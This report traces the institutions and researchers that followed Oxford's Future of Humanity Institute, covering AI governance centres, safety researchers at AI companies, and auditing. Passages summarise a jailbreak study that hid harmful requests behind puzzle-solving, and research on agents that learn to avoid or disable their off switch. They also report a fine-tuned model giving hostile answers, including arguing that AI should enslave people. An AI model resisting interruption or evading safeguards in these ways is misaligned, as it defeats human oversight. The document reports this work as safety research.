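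Much of AIGI's work in 2025 was bringing people together. At ICML, a major machine learning conference held that year in Vancouver, it ran a workshop on technical AI governance, which covers the tools regulators would need to inspect AI systems or verify developers' claims about them. The workshop accepted 64 of 80 submissions as posters. This high acceptance rate suggests the organizers wanted to build a community, much as FHI did with its early AI conferences.

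That summer, AIGI added three panels on AI safety to the main programme of the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva. It also held two workshops there with AI companies, standards bodies and officials from France, Japan and Singapore. The ITU thanked Trager and his team for "invaluable" advice on a related meeting of governments, which is better evidence that AIGI was useful than AIGI's own newsletter is.

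On 25 July 2025, AIGI co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai with Tsinghua University and three other organisations. British, American and Chinese experts discussed how countries might detect an emergency caused by AI and respond together. It is unclear whether any government acted on the discussions. AIGI also held a closed meeting in New Delhi to prepare for India's AI summit of February 2026.

The centre also does research. Ben Harack, a doctoral student, led a report on how states could verify that others are keeping to an international agreement on AI, a question similar to the one Zaidi and Dafoe had asked about nuclear weapons. In a more technical study, AIGI researchers hid harmful requests behind long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving, which got past the safeguards of four AI models from 2025 in at least 94% of attempts. In January 2026 AIGI published a research agenda on using automated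 tools to examine the inner workings of AI models, and in April it invited applications for a programme to train social scientists in AI.

### University posts elsewhere

Some people who worked on governance at FHI became professors. Baobao Zhang, who appears in a photograph of the program's launch team in 2017, is now an associate professor of political science at Syracuse University. She surveys opinion about AI, and in 2021 she led a study of the views of 524 machine learning researchers, which Dafoe co-authored.

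Ding teaches political science at George Washington University and joined GovAI's board around the start of 2025. GovAI called him an associate professor then but an assistant professor in November 2026, so his rank is uncertain. His research grew out of his FHI report on China. In a 2021 paper he argued that countries gain power from a technology by spreading it throughout their economies, and he later wrote a book on how technological revolutions affect the rise and fall of great powers.

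GovAI listed both Zhang and Ding as affiliates when it relaunched. Their posts at FHI are less clear, so it is safer to count them as affiliates than as former employees.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, helped to set up Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He was its founding executive director and directed major research projects there from 2015 to 2020. The centre opened while FHI was still growing and was never a replacement for it. Sandberg calls the two "sibling institutes".

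### Whether the centres continue FHI

Sandberg is proud of how many descendants FHI has but adds that many "are not FHI-like or have different goals". That is a fair description of GovAI, whose questions have become narrower and more immediate. While at FHI, GovAI said on its *About us* web page that it studied the politics of AI systems that might change the world as deeply as the industrial revolution. It also spoke of mapping "crucial considerations", Bostrom's term.

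GovAI now studies how developers should decide what to release, which rules governments should set, what countries need to agree on, and how access to computing power affects all of this. In 2021 its stated mission was to help "humanity" through the transition to advanced AI. In the 2025 report, "decision-makers" replaced "humanity", although GovAI still uses the older wording in its recruitment. Neither GovAI nor AIGI has taken on FHI's research into digital minds or the far future.

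The two organisations also work differently. Sandberg says FHI gave minimal weight to "structure, process, plans, and hierarchy" and held hardly any planning meetings. GovAI has named teams, five research managers and published goals for each year. It did inherit FHI's habit of asking experts to estimate uncertain things. FHI was early to survey AI researchers about when machines might match human abilities, and GovAI has since surveyed specialists about the level of risk at which AI companies should have to act. Righetti's bioterrorism model is similar in spirit to FHI's attempts to estimate the chance of human extinction.

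According to Sandberg, FHI tried to find neglected subjects early, show that researchers could make progress on them, and let them go once they could survive elsewhere. It never intended its successors to be copies, and by that standard GovAI is a success for FHI because it no longer resembles it. AI governance is no longer neglected, since one fellowship in the field attracts 18,000 applications a year. If FHI had followed its own rule, it would by now have been looking for something else to study.

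The resemblance to FHI is closest in hiring. GovAI's research fellows get renewable two-year contracts, much like FHI's, and its research scholars have similar freedom to do research, advise governments or start projects. But the scholars have one year instead of two, and GovAI expects them to work on AI governance, whereas FHI let its scholars choose their subject. AIGI may be a little closer to FHI in this respect. Its two new postdoctoral researchers in 2025 had written their theses on random graphs and quantum networks. Seven doctoral students joined its technical governance programme that autumn, almost as many as the eight who were offered FHI scholarships in 2019.

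## Technical safety researchers in AI companies and small research groups

AI companies had reason to hire from FHI, even though it was in a philosophy faculty, because its technical researchers worked on mathematics and computer science. By the mid-2010s they were publishing at the same machine learning conferences as company researchers. Some of the contacts were older. Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011, according to Sandberg.

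Companies also struggled to find safety researchers. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed Leike for a careers podcast while he was at DeepMind. He said its safety team wanted to hire more people with machine learning doctorates, but too few people both had that training and wanted to work on safety. He thought the field lacked people much more than money. FHI had a few researchers who met both conditions, though it had not necessarily trained them, and Leike already had his doctorate when he arrived.

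### Teaching an agent to disregard its off switch

One early result of these contacts was *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper that Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented at a conference in New York in June 2016. The paper is about agents that use reinforcement learning to work out which actions earn the most reward. If a person sometimes presses a button to stop such an agent, the agent loses reward and may learn to avoid the situations in which people stop it, or to disable the button.

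Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

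A second example shows how an agent can end up beyond its operator's reach. The agent can receive a reward of 0.9 at every step in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 at every step on a route where the operator might. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Without interruptions, the rewards on the route are worth 2 in total, compared with 1.8 in the other place. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account will therefore choose the smaller reward and never encounter the operator again.

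Orseau and Armstrong wanted the agent to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They did this in three steps:

1. An interruption takes over the agent's behaviour and leaves its surroundings unchanged. While it lasts, the agent follows a substitute set of instructions, such as "stop moving", as if it had chosen to do so.
2. The agent learns with a rule that ignores these forced actions. One standard method, Q-learning, already does this. It values an action by adding the reward just received to the value of the best action available next, whether or not the agent goes on to take it.
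3. The button works only some of the time at first, and its reliability rises towards 100% as the agent learns. Otherwise, constant interruptions could stop the agent from exploring enough to find the best behaviour.

Sarsa, a similar method, fails the second step. Q-learning updates its estimates towards *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), where *r* is the reward, *γ* is the discount for delay, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated value of taking action *a′* in the next situation, *s′*. Sarsa leaves out "max" and uses the action the agent actually took, which lowers the estimate if somebody forced that action. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by having Sarsa use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead.

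They proved that both Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa eventually learn the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, if the environment is finite and the agent can get from any situation to any other. They also proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that no real computer could run. This was a counterexample to the fear, expressed in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and elsewhere, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would resist being switched off.

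The third step is awkward for an emergency button because the proof requires the button to fail occasionally while the agent is learning. Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the designers had given the agent the right reward, and they left open whether their approach would work for methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) reports that policy-gradient methods, one family of these, are not safely interruptible, although a simple change sometimes fixes this. Companies now mostly use policy-gradient methods when they train language models by reinforcement learning, so the 2016 proofs do not cover those models.

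The same paper turned the problem into a small test. An agent in a grid can earn more reward by taking a detour to press a button that disables its interruption mechanism. A safely interruptible agent does not press the button.

FHI contributed earlier research to this work as well as Armstrong's time. He had written an FHI report in 2010 on making an agent indifferent to certain events, and the 2016 paper describes his later proposal to compensate agents for interruptions as a first attempt at the problem. In FHI's announcement, Orseau praised Armstrong's creativity and technical skill and expected the two organisations to work together again. By 2018, Leike described FHI as one of DeepMind's regular collaborators on safety.

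### Jan Leike at three companies

Leike earned his doctorate in reinforcement learning at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, whose theory of idealised agents Orseau and Armstrong used in their proof. FHI then employed Leike as a postdoctoral researcher for about six months, and he kept a looser affiliation as a research associate until at least March 2018.

He told Wiblin and Harris that he had chosen FHI to do theoretical research. He then changed his mind because few people were running experiments on AI safety, progress seemed easier through experiments, and DeepMind was a better place to run them. DeepMind's safety team was so small that all three of the company's founders interviewed him.

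Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, says that Leike worked at DeepMind for four years and joined OpenAI in early 2021, so his months at FHI were probably in the second half of 2016. The table shows his main work alongside his employer at the time.

| Employer | Approximate dates | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | Late 2016 | Theoretical research |
| DeepMind | Around the start of 2017 to early 2021 | First version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (2017); a plan for extending it to harder tasks (2018) |
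| OpenAI | Early 2021 to May 2024 | InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the alignment of GPT-4; co-leadership of the Superalignment team |
| Anthropic | From May 2024 | Co-leadership of the Alignment Science team |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is useful because people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot define. In a 2017 joint project between DeepMind and OpenAI, Leike and five co-authors used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched short video clips in pairs and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip, or called it a tie. A separate program, the reward model, learned to predict these choices and turned its predictions into a score. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trained the robot to earn a high score.

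Leike said this can go wrong when people stop giving feedback while the robot is still learning. The robot starts to move in ways the reward model was not trained on, but the reward model scores these movements with the same confidence. The robot may then learn something strange that earns a high score.

With language models, people compare written answers instead of videos. At OpenAI, Leike co-wrote the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with this method. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used the same method for ChatGPT.

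FHI deserves little direct credit for the method. Leike went there to do theory and left to do the experimental work that made him well known. He also had another link to DeepMind through Hutter, who had supervised both his doctorate and that of Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and co-author of the 2017 paper. FHI may still have encouraged Leike's interest in safety, but he didn't say so in the interview.

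The method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Most of Leike's later research deals with tasks too difficult for people to judge. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, began leading the new Superalignment team. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power and set it a four-year deadline. Leike expected people to need help working out how to control a vastly superhuman system, so he wanted to build an AI system about as capable as a human alignment researcher, make sure it was trustworthy, and have it do much of the remaining work.

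In one experiment, the team used a weak model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. The stronger model did better than its supervisor, but not as well as it could have if trained on correct answers. Leike and Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former FHI intern, are among the authors listed on the paper about this experiment.

Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He complained publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He joined Anthropic the same month, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*.

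Jan Leike's title at the end of 2026 is uncertain. His website in March 2025 and an undated MATS profile, *Jan Leike*, describe him as co-leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger the company's alignment science lead. These descriptions are consistent if Hubinger is the other co-leader.

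Other researchers at Anthropic have made progress on the automated researcher that Leike proposed at OpenAI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, out of a smaller model. Claude's best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving Claude the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help. Chen and colleagues chose the ten problems partly because they all had public tests, which let Claude measure its own progress. Tasks that people cannot judge, which concern Leike most, remain harder to automate.

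### Names in photographs and author lists

Leike's career is unusually easy to trace. Other people appear in FHI's photographs and author lists, but that is poor evidence that they worked there. For example, Sandberg's report has a picture of six people discussing AI safety at FHI in January 2018. They include Leike, who had already left for DeepMind, and Shahar Avin, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

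Author lists also don't reliably show who worked at FHI. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* page includes a 2018 report by seven people on using machine learning to predict the judgements people reach after careful thought. The page doesn't show which of the seven FHI employed. Safety researchers at the time often wrote papers with people from other institutions, so counting every co-author as an FHI researcher could credit FHI with a large share of the field.

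On the firmest evidence, the list of technical hires is therefore very short. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each hired Leike, a former employee of the institute, and OpenAI also hired Aschenbrenner, a former intern. Allan Dafoe and Miles Brundage also joined AI companies, but to work on policy. The real number of technical hires is probably higher, because Ough mentions dozens of alumni without listing them, and some of them work at AI companies.

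### Researchers who stayed outside the large companies

Owain Evans worked on AI alignment at FHI and now leads Truthful AI, a small research group in Berkeley, California. While at FHI he helped create TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. It has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and politics, chosen because some people would answer them wrongly out of superstition or misunderstanding. When the test came out in 2021, the best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

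The larger models generally did worse than the smaller ones because they were better at imitating human writing, including its mistakes. These scores are now out of date, but the companies found the test useful almost immediately. OpenAI used this outside researcher's test to check Leike's work on InstructGPT, which gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

Ough says that Evans built the test with two research scholars. That seems slightly wrong, because Evans's only co-authors on the paper were Stephanie Lin, who was at Oxford, and Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, so even this project was partly a collaboration with a company.

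In 2025, Evans and his colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without warning them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a harmless reason for the flaws, such as a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

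Katja Grace studies when advanced AI might arrive and what experts expect from it. Ough says that she, Evans and others started the project that became AI Impacts, an organisation that collects evidence on these questions. Grace's post at FHI is unclear, so she is best counted as an affiliate. In her first large survey, which she wrote with Evans and Dafoe, AI researchers expected AI to match people within a few decades and saw some chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

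Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Sandberg sees good reason to doubt such forecasts, because the experts disagree widely and expertise in AI does not make someone good at predicting it. He still finds the surveys informative about what people in the field believe. A company could run similar surveys, but respondents might trust its motives less.

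Armstrong left to co-found Aligned AI, an Oxford start-up where he is chief mathematician. Ough describes the company as trying to develop fundamentally safe AI. Founders can choose what to work on more freely than employees, but they have to find customers or investors who want the result.

### What the companies gave and what they cost

Leike described several advantages of working at DeepMind in 2018. Research engineers built and tested models, which left researchers more time for ideas. Two famous professors sat across from his desk, and he could follow the company's other projects. His main complaint was that he had too much to do, because so few people worked on safety. FHI also had interesting colleagues, but it could not offer a large engineering staff or access to DeepMind's most advanced models.

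Access to models also affects what researchers can find out. Evans's group discovered the hostile answers after training GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI sells to the public, which let the group see what the model wrote but not its internal activity. In June 2025, OpenAI's own researchers, who could examine that activity, found a pattern resembling a villainous character that helped to explain the answers.

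Computing power was a less secure benefit than it first appeared. When Leike resigned from OpenAI, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough of it, although the company had promised them a fifth of its total. A research group inside a company has to compete with products for it. Leike could choose research questions at OpenAI and lead a team to study them, but he could not decide how much the company would invest in the work.

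There is less evidence about freedom to publish. Leike's selected publications include safety research from both DeepMind and OpenAI, so neither company stopped him from publishing his main results. The list can't include work that a company kept private, and he doesn't seem to have complained publicly about work being withheld.

Senior researchers at Anthropic can evidently criticise the company quite openly. According to Stanciuc, when Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives, Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. His reply also suggests that working at a company with a large safety team had not made him confident that it would solve the problem in time.

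## Policy and governance staff inside AI companies

Some FHI researchers joined AI companies to influence company decisions, including when to release models and which rules to support. Miles Brundage did this at OpenAI until 2024, and Allan Dafoe still does it at Google DeepMind.

Much of the work happens before a model is released. Brundage's teams started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to get a model to do harmful things so that the company can fix the problems. They also led the work on the company's first system cards, which describe how a company tested a model and what risks it found. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage says that he also advised the company's executives and board, and that his teams published research on regulation and on the control of computing hardware.

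Dafoe described similar duties in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. His team tested Google's most capable models for dangerous abilities and tried to forecast when new ones would appear. It also advised on regulation and looked ahead to problems that more powerful AI might bring. Dafoe called the team "quite small" and said it worked closely with the company's technical safety and policy staff.

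### Working with the companies before joining them

In 2017 FHI organised a workshop on malicious uses of AI, which led the following year to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report Sandberg calls influential. Brundage, then at FHI, was the lead author. His co-authors included Dafoe and Garfinkel from FHI, and Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later helped to found Anthropic.

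The group considered attacks on computer systems, physical attacks with machines such as drones, and political manipulation. They urged AI researchers to think about misuse when deciding what to work on and what to publish. OpenAI faced that choice in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, which it released in stages, starting with a smaller version, because it worried about misuse of the largest one. Brundage had joined the company by then and was involved in the release.

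OpenAI therefore already knew how Brundage worked when it hired him later in 2018. DeepMind knew Dafoe equally well, as he had informally advised two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, while he ran GovAI. Dafoe's website also lists a 2020 paper he wrote, mostly with DeepMind researchers, on how AI systems could learn to cooperate with each other and with people.

FHI deserves some credit for these contacts because it organised the workshop and employed the report's lead author. But it did not lead either man to AI policy. Brundage says he chose the subject around 2012, four years before he came to Oxford. When OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015, he stayed up all night writing about what it might mean. Dafoe had begun working on the politics of AI while he was at Yale.

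### Miles Brundage at OpenAI

Brundage came to FHI in 2016 after working at the US Department of Energy and studying for a doctorate on science and society at Arizona State University. *Miles Brundage*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, lists him as a research fellow at FHI, so he counts as an employed alumnus. At OpenAI he started as a research scientist on the policy team and became head of policy research. His last post there was senior adviser for artificial general intelligence (AGI) readiness. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

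Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that he worked there for seven years, but Brundage's own figure of just over six fits the dates better.

He left partly because he could not publish everything he wanted to. OpenAI had become so prominent, and people examined its publications from so many angles, that some subjects were difficult to write about. He thought a company could reasonably set some limits, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules, but the limits had become too much for him.

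He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased. He found it hard to be impartial about an organisation whose staff he worked with every day, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. His job at OpenAI gave him inside knowledge of rapid AI progress, but he had noticed that people often dismiss warnings about it as hype when they come from the industry.

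Finally, he felt he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board a good deal about what OpenAI still needed to do, and he believed he could be more effective outside the company in helping the rest of the world prepare.

Brundage left on much friendlier terms than Leike had five months earlier. He called the post essentially his dream job and still encouraged most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it. But he also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. The company then split up his AGI Readiness team, moving its economists under the new chief economist and the other members to various teams.

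### Allan Dafoe at Google DeepMind

The University of Oxford described Dafoe as a senior research fellow in the international politics of AI at FHI and director of its AI governance programme. DeepMind hired him in 2021. He was at first head of long-term strategy and governance, according to *Allan Dafoe*, a profile by IGCC, a University of California research institute. By July 2024 he was director of frontier safety and governance. He says in *Select Recorded Talks* that his work at that time included overseeing risk assessment, policy and tests for dangerous capabilities.

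GovAI now gives his title as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance. "Strategy" has replaced "safety" in the title, and it is unclear whether he still oversees the tests.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he could give better advice from inside DeepMind, where he would understand the decisions and reach more of the people making them. He believes that much depends on a few individuals at turning points in history, and on the ideas available to them. He also considers Hassabis and Legg unusually wise and safety-conscious, so he sees helping them as good in itself. He already worked for them when he said this, so his praise is weak evidence. His broader argument still applies if they are average in these respects, as long as they will make important decisions and listen to advice.

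His publications since the move deal more with practical tests and standards than his work at FHI did. In 2023 he co-wrote one paper on testing models for extreme risks and another proposing a scale for measuring progress towards AGI. A 2024 paper reported tests for dangerous capabilities. Toby Shevlane, whom GovAI counted among its FHI people in 2021, led the paper on extreme risks while at DeepMind. He has since left to co-found Mantic, an AI forecasting company, where he is chief executive.

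FHI's former governance researchers also kept working together across rival companies. While at OpenAI, Brundage co-wrote a 2023 paper on international institutions for AI with Dafoe and others. Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI, led the OpenAI team that Dafoe called his own team's partner.

The clearest change to come out of Dafoe's area of DeepMind is its Frontier Safety Framework. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, announced the first version on 17 May 2024. The company has since updated it three times. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published that April, describes a process that works roughly like this:

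1. Staff work out how a model could cause severe harm and define the minimum abilities it would need to do so. One of these thresholds is the ability to do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.
2. They test models for these abilities. The tests include a safety margin so that they raise an alarm before a model reaches a threshold.
3. After an alarm, staff assess how close the model is and plan a response, which may include monitoring its use or protecting it better against theft.
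4. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Somebody with the right authority in the company has to accept it before a public release.

The 2026 version added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One applies if Google can no longer rule out that a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough to significantly undermine human control.

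DeepMind was the third AI company to adopt a policy of this kind. Dafoe and his colleagues did not invent the idea, but they helped turn it into a working procedure at one of the largest AI companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such policies before DeepMind's latest update and found that the policies all share features such as capability thresholds.

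### The windfall clause

FHI researchers also proposed a commitment that would have cost AI companies much more, the windfall clause. A company that signs one promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. The proposal came in 2020 from Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors, including Dafoe, Leung, Garfinkel and Flynn. O'Keefe now directs research at the Institute for Law & AI. His own position at FHI is unclear, although FHI's governance centre published the proposal as a report.

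A clause of this kind can measure profits against world economic output. In an invented example where the world produces $100 trillion a year, a company gives away none of its first $100 billion in annual profit (0.1% of world output), 1% of any profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% of anything above that.

| Annual profit | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | nothing | 0% |
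| $500 billion | $4 billion | 0.8% |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10.5% |

In the last case the company pays $9 billion on the middle band and $200 billion on the second trillion. Divided equally among the world's eight billion people, that would be about $26 each a year, and the company would keep nearly $1.8 trillion.

The timing matters because the promise is cheap while no company expects to have to keep it. If a company thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of making $2 trillion in a given year, its expected payment for that year is only $209 million. Once it has made those profits, the same promise costs a thousand times as much, and its shareholders have a strong reason to oppose it.

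That is also the idea's main weakness. A company could promise generously while the promise costs little, then try to escape it by moving profits into a business the clause does not cover. Investors might prefer a competitor that had made no such promise.

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent. But the cap did not apply to the company's own profits, and OpenAI adopted it before the FHI report came out. OpenAI then dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, as large profits became easier to imagine, which is roughly what a sceptic about the windfall clause would have predicted.

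Two of the co-authors, Dafoe and Leung, later joined companies that could have adopted the clause. Neither seems to have said whether they argued for it there. The companies have been much more willing to adopt testing and safety frameworks, which they write themselves and can revise whenever they choose.

### Whether insiders change what companies do

People who defend these jobs say insiders can shape decisions outsiders never see. Critics reply that employing such people makes a company look more responsible while leaving it free to ignore them.

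OpenAI's red teaming and system cards support the first view. Brundage's teams did that work, and outsiders can now read the results. Someone else might eventually have introduced similar practices, but a research institute in Oxford could not have run them for the company.

His private advice is harder to assess, because the secrecy that makes an inside job valuable also makes its results hard to prove. He told OpenAI's board where he thought the company fell short but did not list the gaps when he left, so nobody outside can check whether OpenAI has closed them.

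There is better evidence that companies can overrule their safety and policy staff. Leike's trouble getting computing power at OpenAI is one example. Even directors, who have formal powers that policy advisers lack, can lose such a conflict. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned within days. Two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, then left the board. Both now sit on GovAI's board, and Toner also co-wrote the malicious-use report.

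A company can also reconsider a decision after the staff who worked on it have left. In March 2025 OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety, which said the company had been more cautious about GPT-2 than the model's abilities seemed to justify. Brundage, who had left and was free to comment publicly, praised much of the document but accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of how it releases models. He worried that the company was shifting the burden of proof onto people who raise safety concerns.

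Google DeepMind says in its 2026 Frontier Safety Framework that it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure", but it devotes only one paragraph to the subject. In a blog post, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a GovAI team member criticised the company for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The critic also wanted firmer commitments to involve outside experts, but judged the new version an improvement overall.

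In the post, the writer gave a personal view, not GovAI's, but thanked Anderljung and other GovAI staff for comments. Dafoe's continuing tie to GovAI evidently did not prevent public criticism. There seems to be no public case of Dafoe's team stopping a release, but such a case might never be disclosed, so this doesn't show that the team lacks influence.

Dafoe's academic work suggests a deeper problem for insiders. Before he turned to AI, he studied technological determinism, the view that technology drives history in ways people cannot easily resist. He argues that nobody has to adopt a new technology at first, but once one group gains a military or economic advantage from it, rivals have to follow or lose out. If AI works like this, a company that slows down on its safety staff's advice may lose ground to one that does not. Dafoe accepts that some efforts meet equal opposing pressure,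 and says people should focus on those that will have a lasting effect.

Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that some safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant companies provided similar protection. It can also consider what other public models already do when it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. Releasing one more model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available with few safeguards. But if every company reasons this way, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them, however good the advice staff give at the others.

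### Auditing the companies from outside

Brundage wants to give outsiders some of the access that only insiders have now. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he expected to lose access to some information, but he thought the gap between the companies' best systems and the public ones was fairly small. By August 2025, Ashwin Acharya was warning about the systems that companies kept for internal use. If the gap grows, outsiders can learn less from released models.

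In 2025 Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank he runs as executive director, and it launched publicly on 15 January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices. Auditors would need secure access to information the company does not publish.

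He and more than 30 co-authors proposed four levels of assurance. The first resembles the limited outside testing that companies already arrange. The fourth would be strict enough for governments to rely on in an international agreement.

AVERI's staff mostly work on standards and on ways to make audits cheaper. They plan a few pilot audits with companies, but AVERI does not want to become a large auditing firm. The staff helped write a first standard, which Brundage considers only a start. One of them, Sean McGregor, has developed a method for judging how reliable an AI test is. An auditor could use it on a company's internal tests and vouch for their quality without revealing the data.

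Brundage told Kahn that companies "kind of write their own rules", because nobody forces them to work with outside experts. He hopes that insurers, investors and business customers will demand audits even where governments do not. In an April 2026 podcast episode, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), he discussed the weaknesses of California's and New York's AI laws and argued for auditing whole companies instead of one model at a time.

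When AVERI launched, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking to fund 14 staff for two years. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded FHI, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes its own AI standards and so has a commercial interest in audits. No donor provides more than half of the money.

AVERI is independent of the AI companies but still needs their cooperation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free credit to use their models. That is much less than the access to internal records that a full audit would require. Auditing methods are also immature. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the ways of evaluating them. Auditors need both technical and policy knowledge,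 and according to Kahn, the few people who have both often get lucrative job offers from the companies they would be auditing.

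## UK government and the bodies that advise it

A government could require AI companies to grant the access that Brundage's auditors have to ask for, but Britain had not done so by early December 2026. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced models only when companies agree to share them. Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI, has probably risen higher in British government than any other FHI alum. She was AISI's chief technology officer for about three years and advised two prime ministers.

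### From research to office

FHI tried to reach governments from its early years. Sandberg recalls that the Oxford Martin School, under Ian Goldin, wanted its institutes to answer the "so what?" question about their research, and supported work with policymakers around the world when possible. FHI usually took important findings to officials, entrepreneurs and others who might use them, as well as to other academics.

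Researchers who want to influence British policy often begin with Parliament. A select committee, a group of MPs or peers who examine one subject, asks for written evidence and then questions some experts. Giving evidence takes a researcher only a few days, but ministers can reject the committee's recommendations.

A secondment brings a junior researcher further into government by placing them in a department for some months while they keep their old job. The department gains a specialist quickly, and the researcher learns which proposals officials could carry out. GovAI has supported secondments to the government's technology department. Other researchers write policy reports with people who know Whitehall. A few take permanent government jobs and attend the meetings where ministers and officials make decisions.

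Few careers follow these steps in order. Ord co-wrote a policy report and stayed at Oxford. Leung contributed to the same report, but she moved into government from a company.

### *Future Proof* and its proposals

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published the report, *Future Proof*, in June 2021. The centre is an independent London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks, which are disasters on the scale of a severe pandemic or worse. It focuses on AI, biosecurity and how the government manages risk.

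Ord, then a senior research fellow at FHI, wrote *Future Proof* with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther of the centre. GovAI's staff profile *Jade Leung* lists the chapter on AI among Leung's publications. She had left GovAI before the report came out, so the known contributors from FHI were one current employee and one who had recently left. *Future Proof* opens with Britain after the Second World War, when the country rebuilt its economy, founded the National Health Service and helped to set up new international institutions, and it describes the pandemic as a similar opportunity.

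The table compares four of their proposals with what the government later did.

| Proposal in 2021 | What the government did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bring more technical AI expertise into government | Created AISI in 2023 | Adopted, on a large scale |
| Keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons | Promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use them | Changed to a weaker promise |
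| Appoint a chief risk officer for the whole government | Created a head of resilience in 2022 | Changed to a more limited post |
| Screen all orders for synthetic DNA | Issued voluntary screening guidance in 2024 | Adopted without compulsion |

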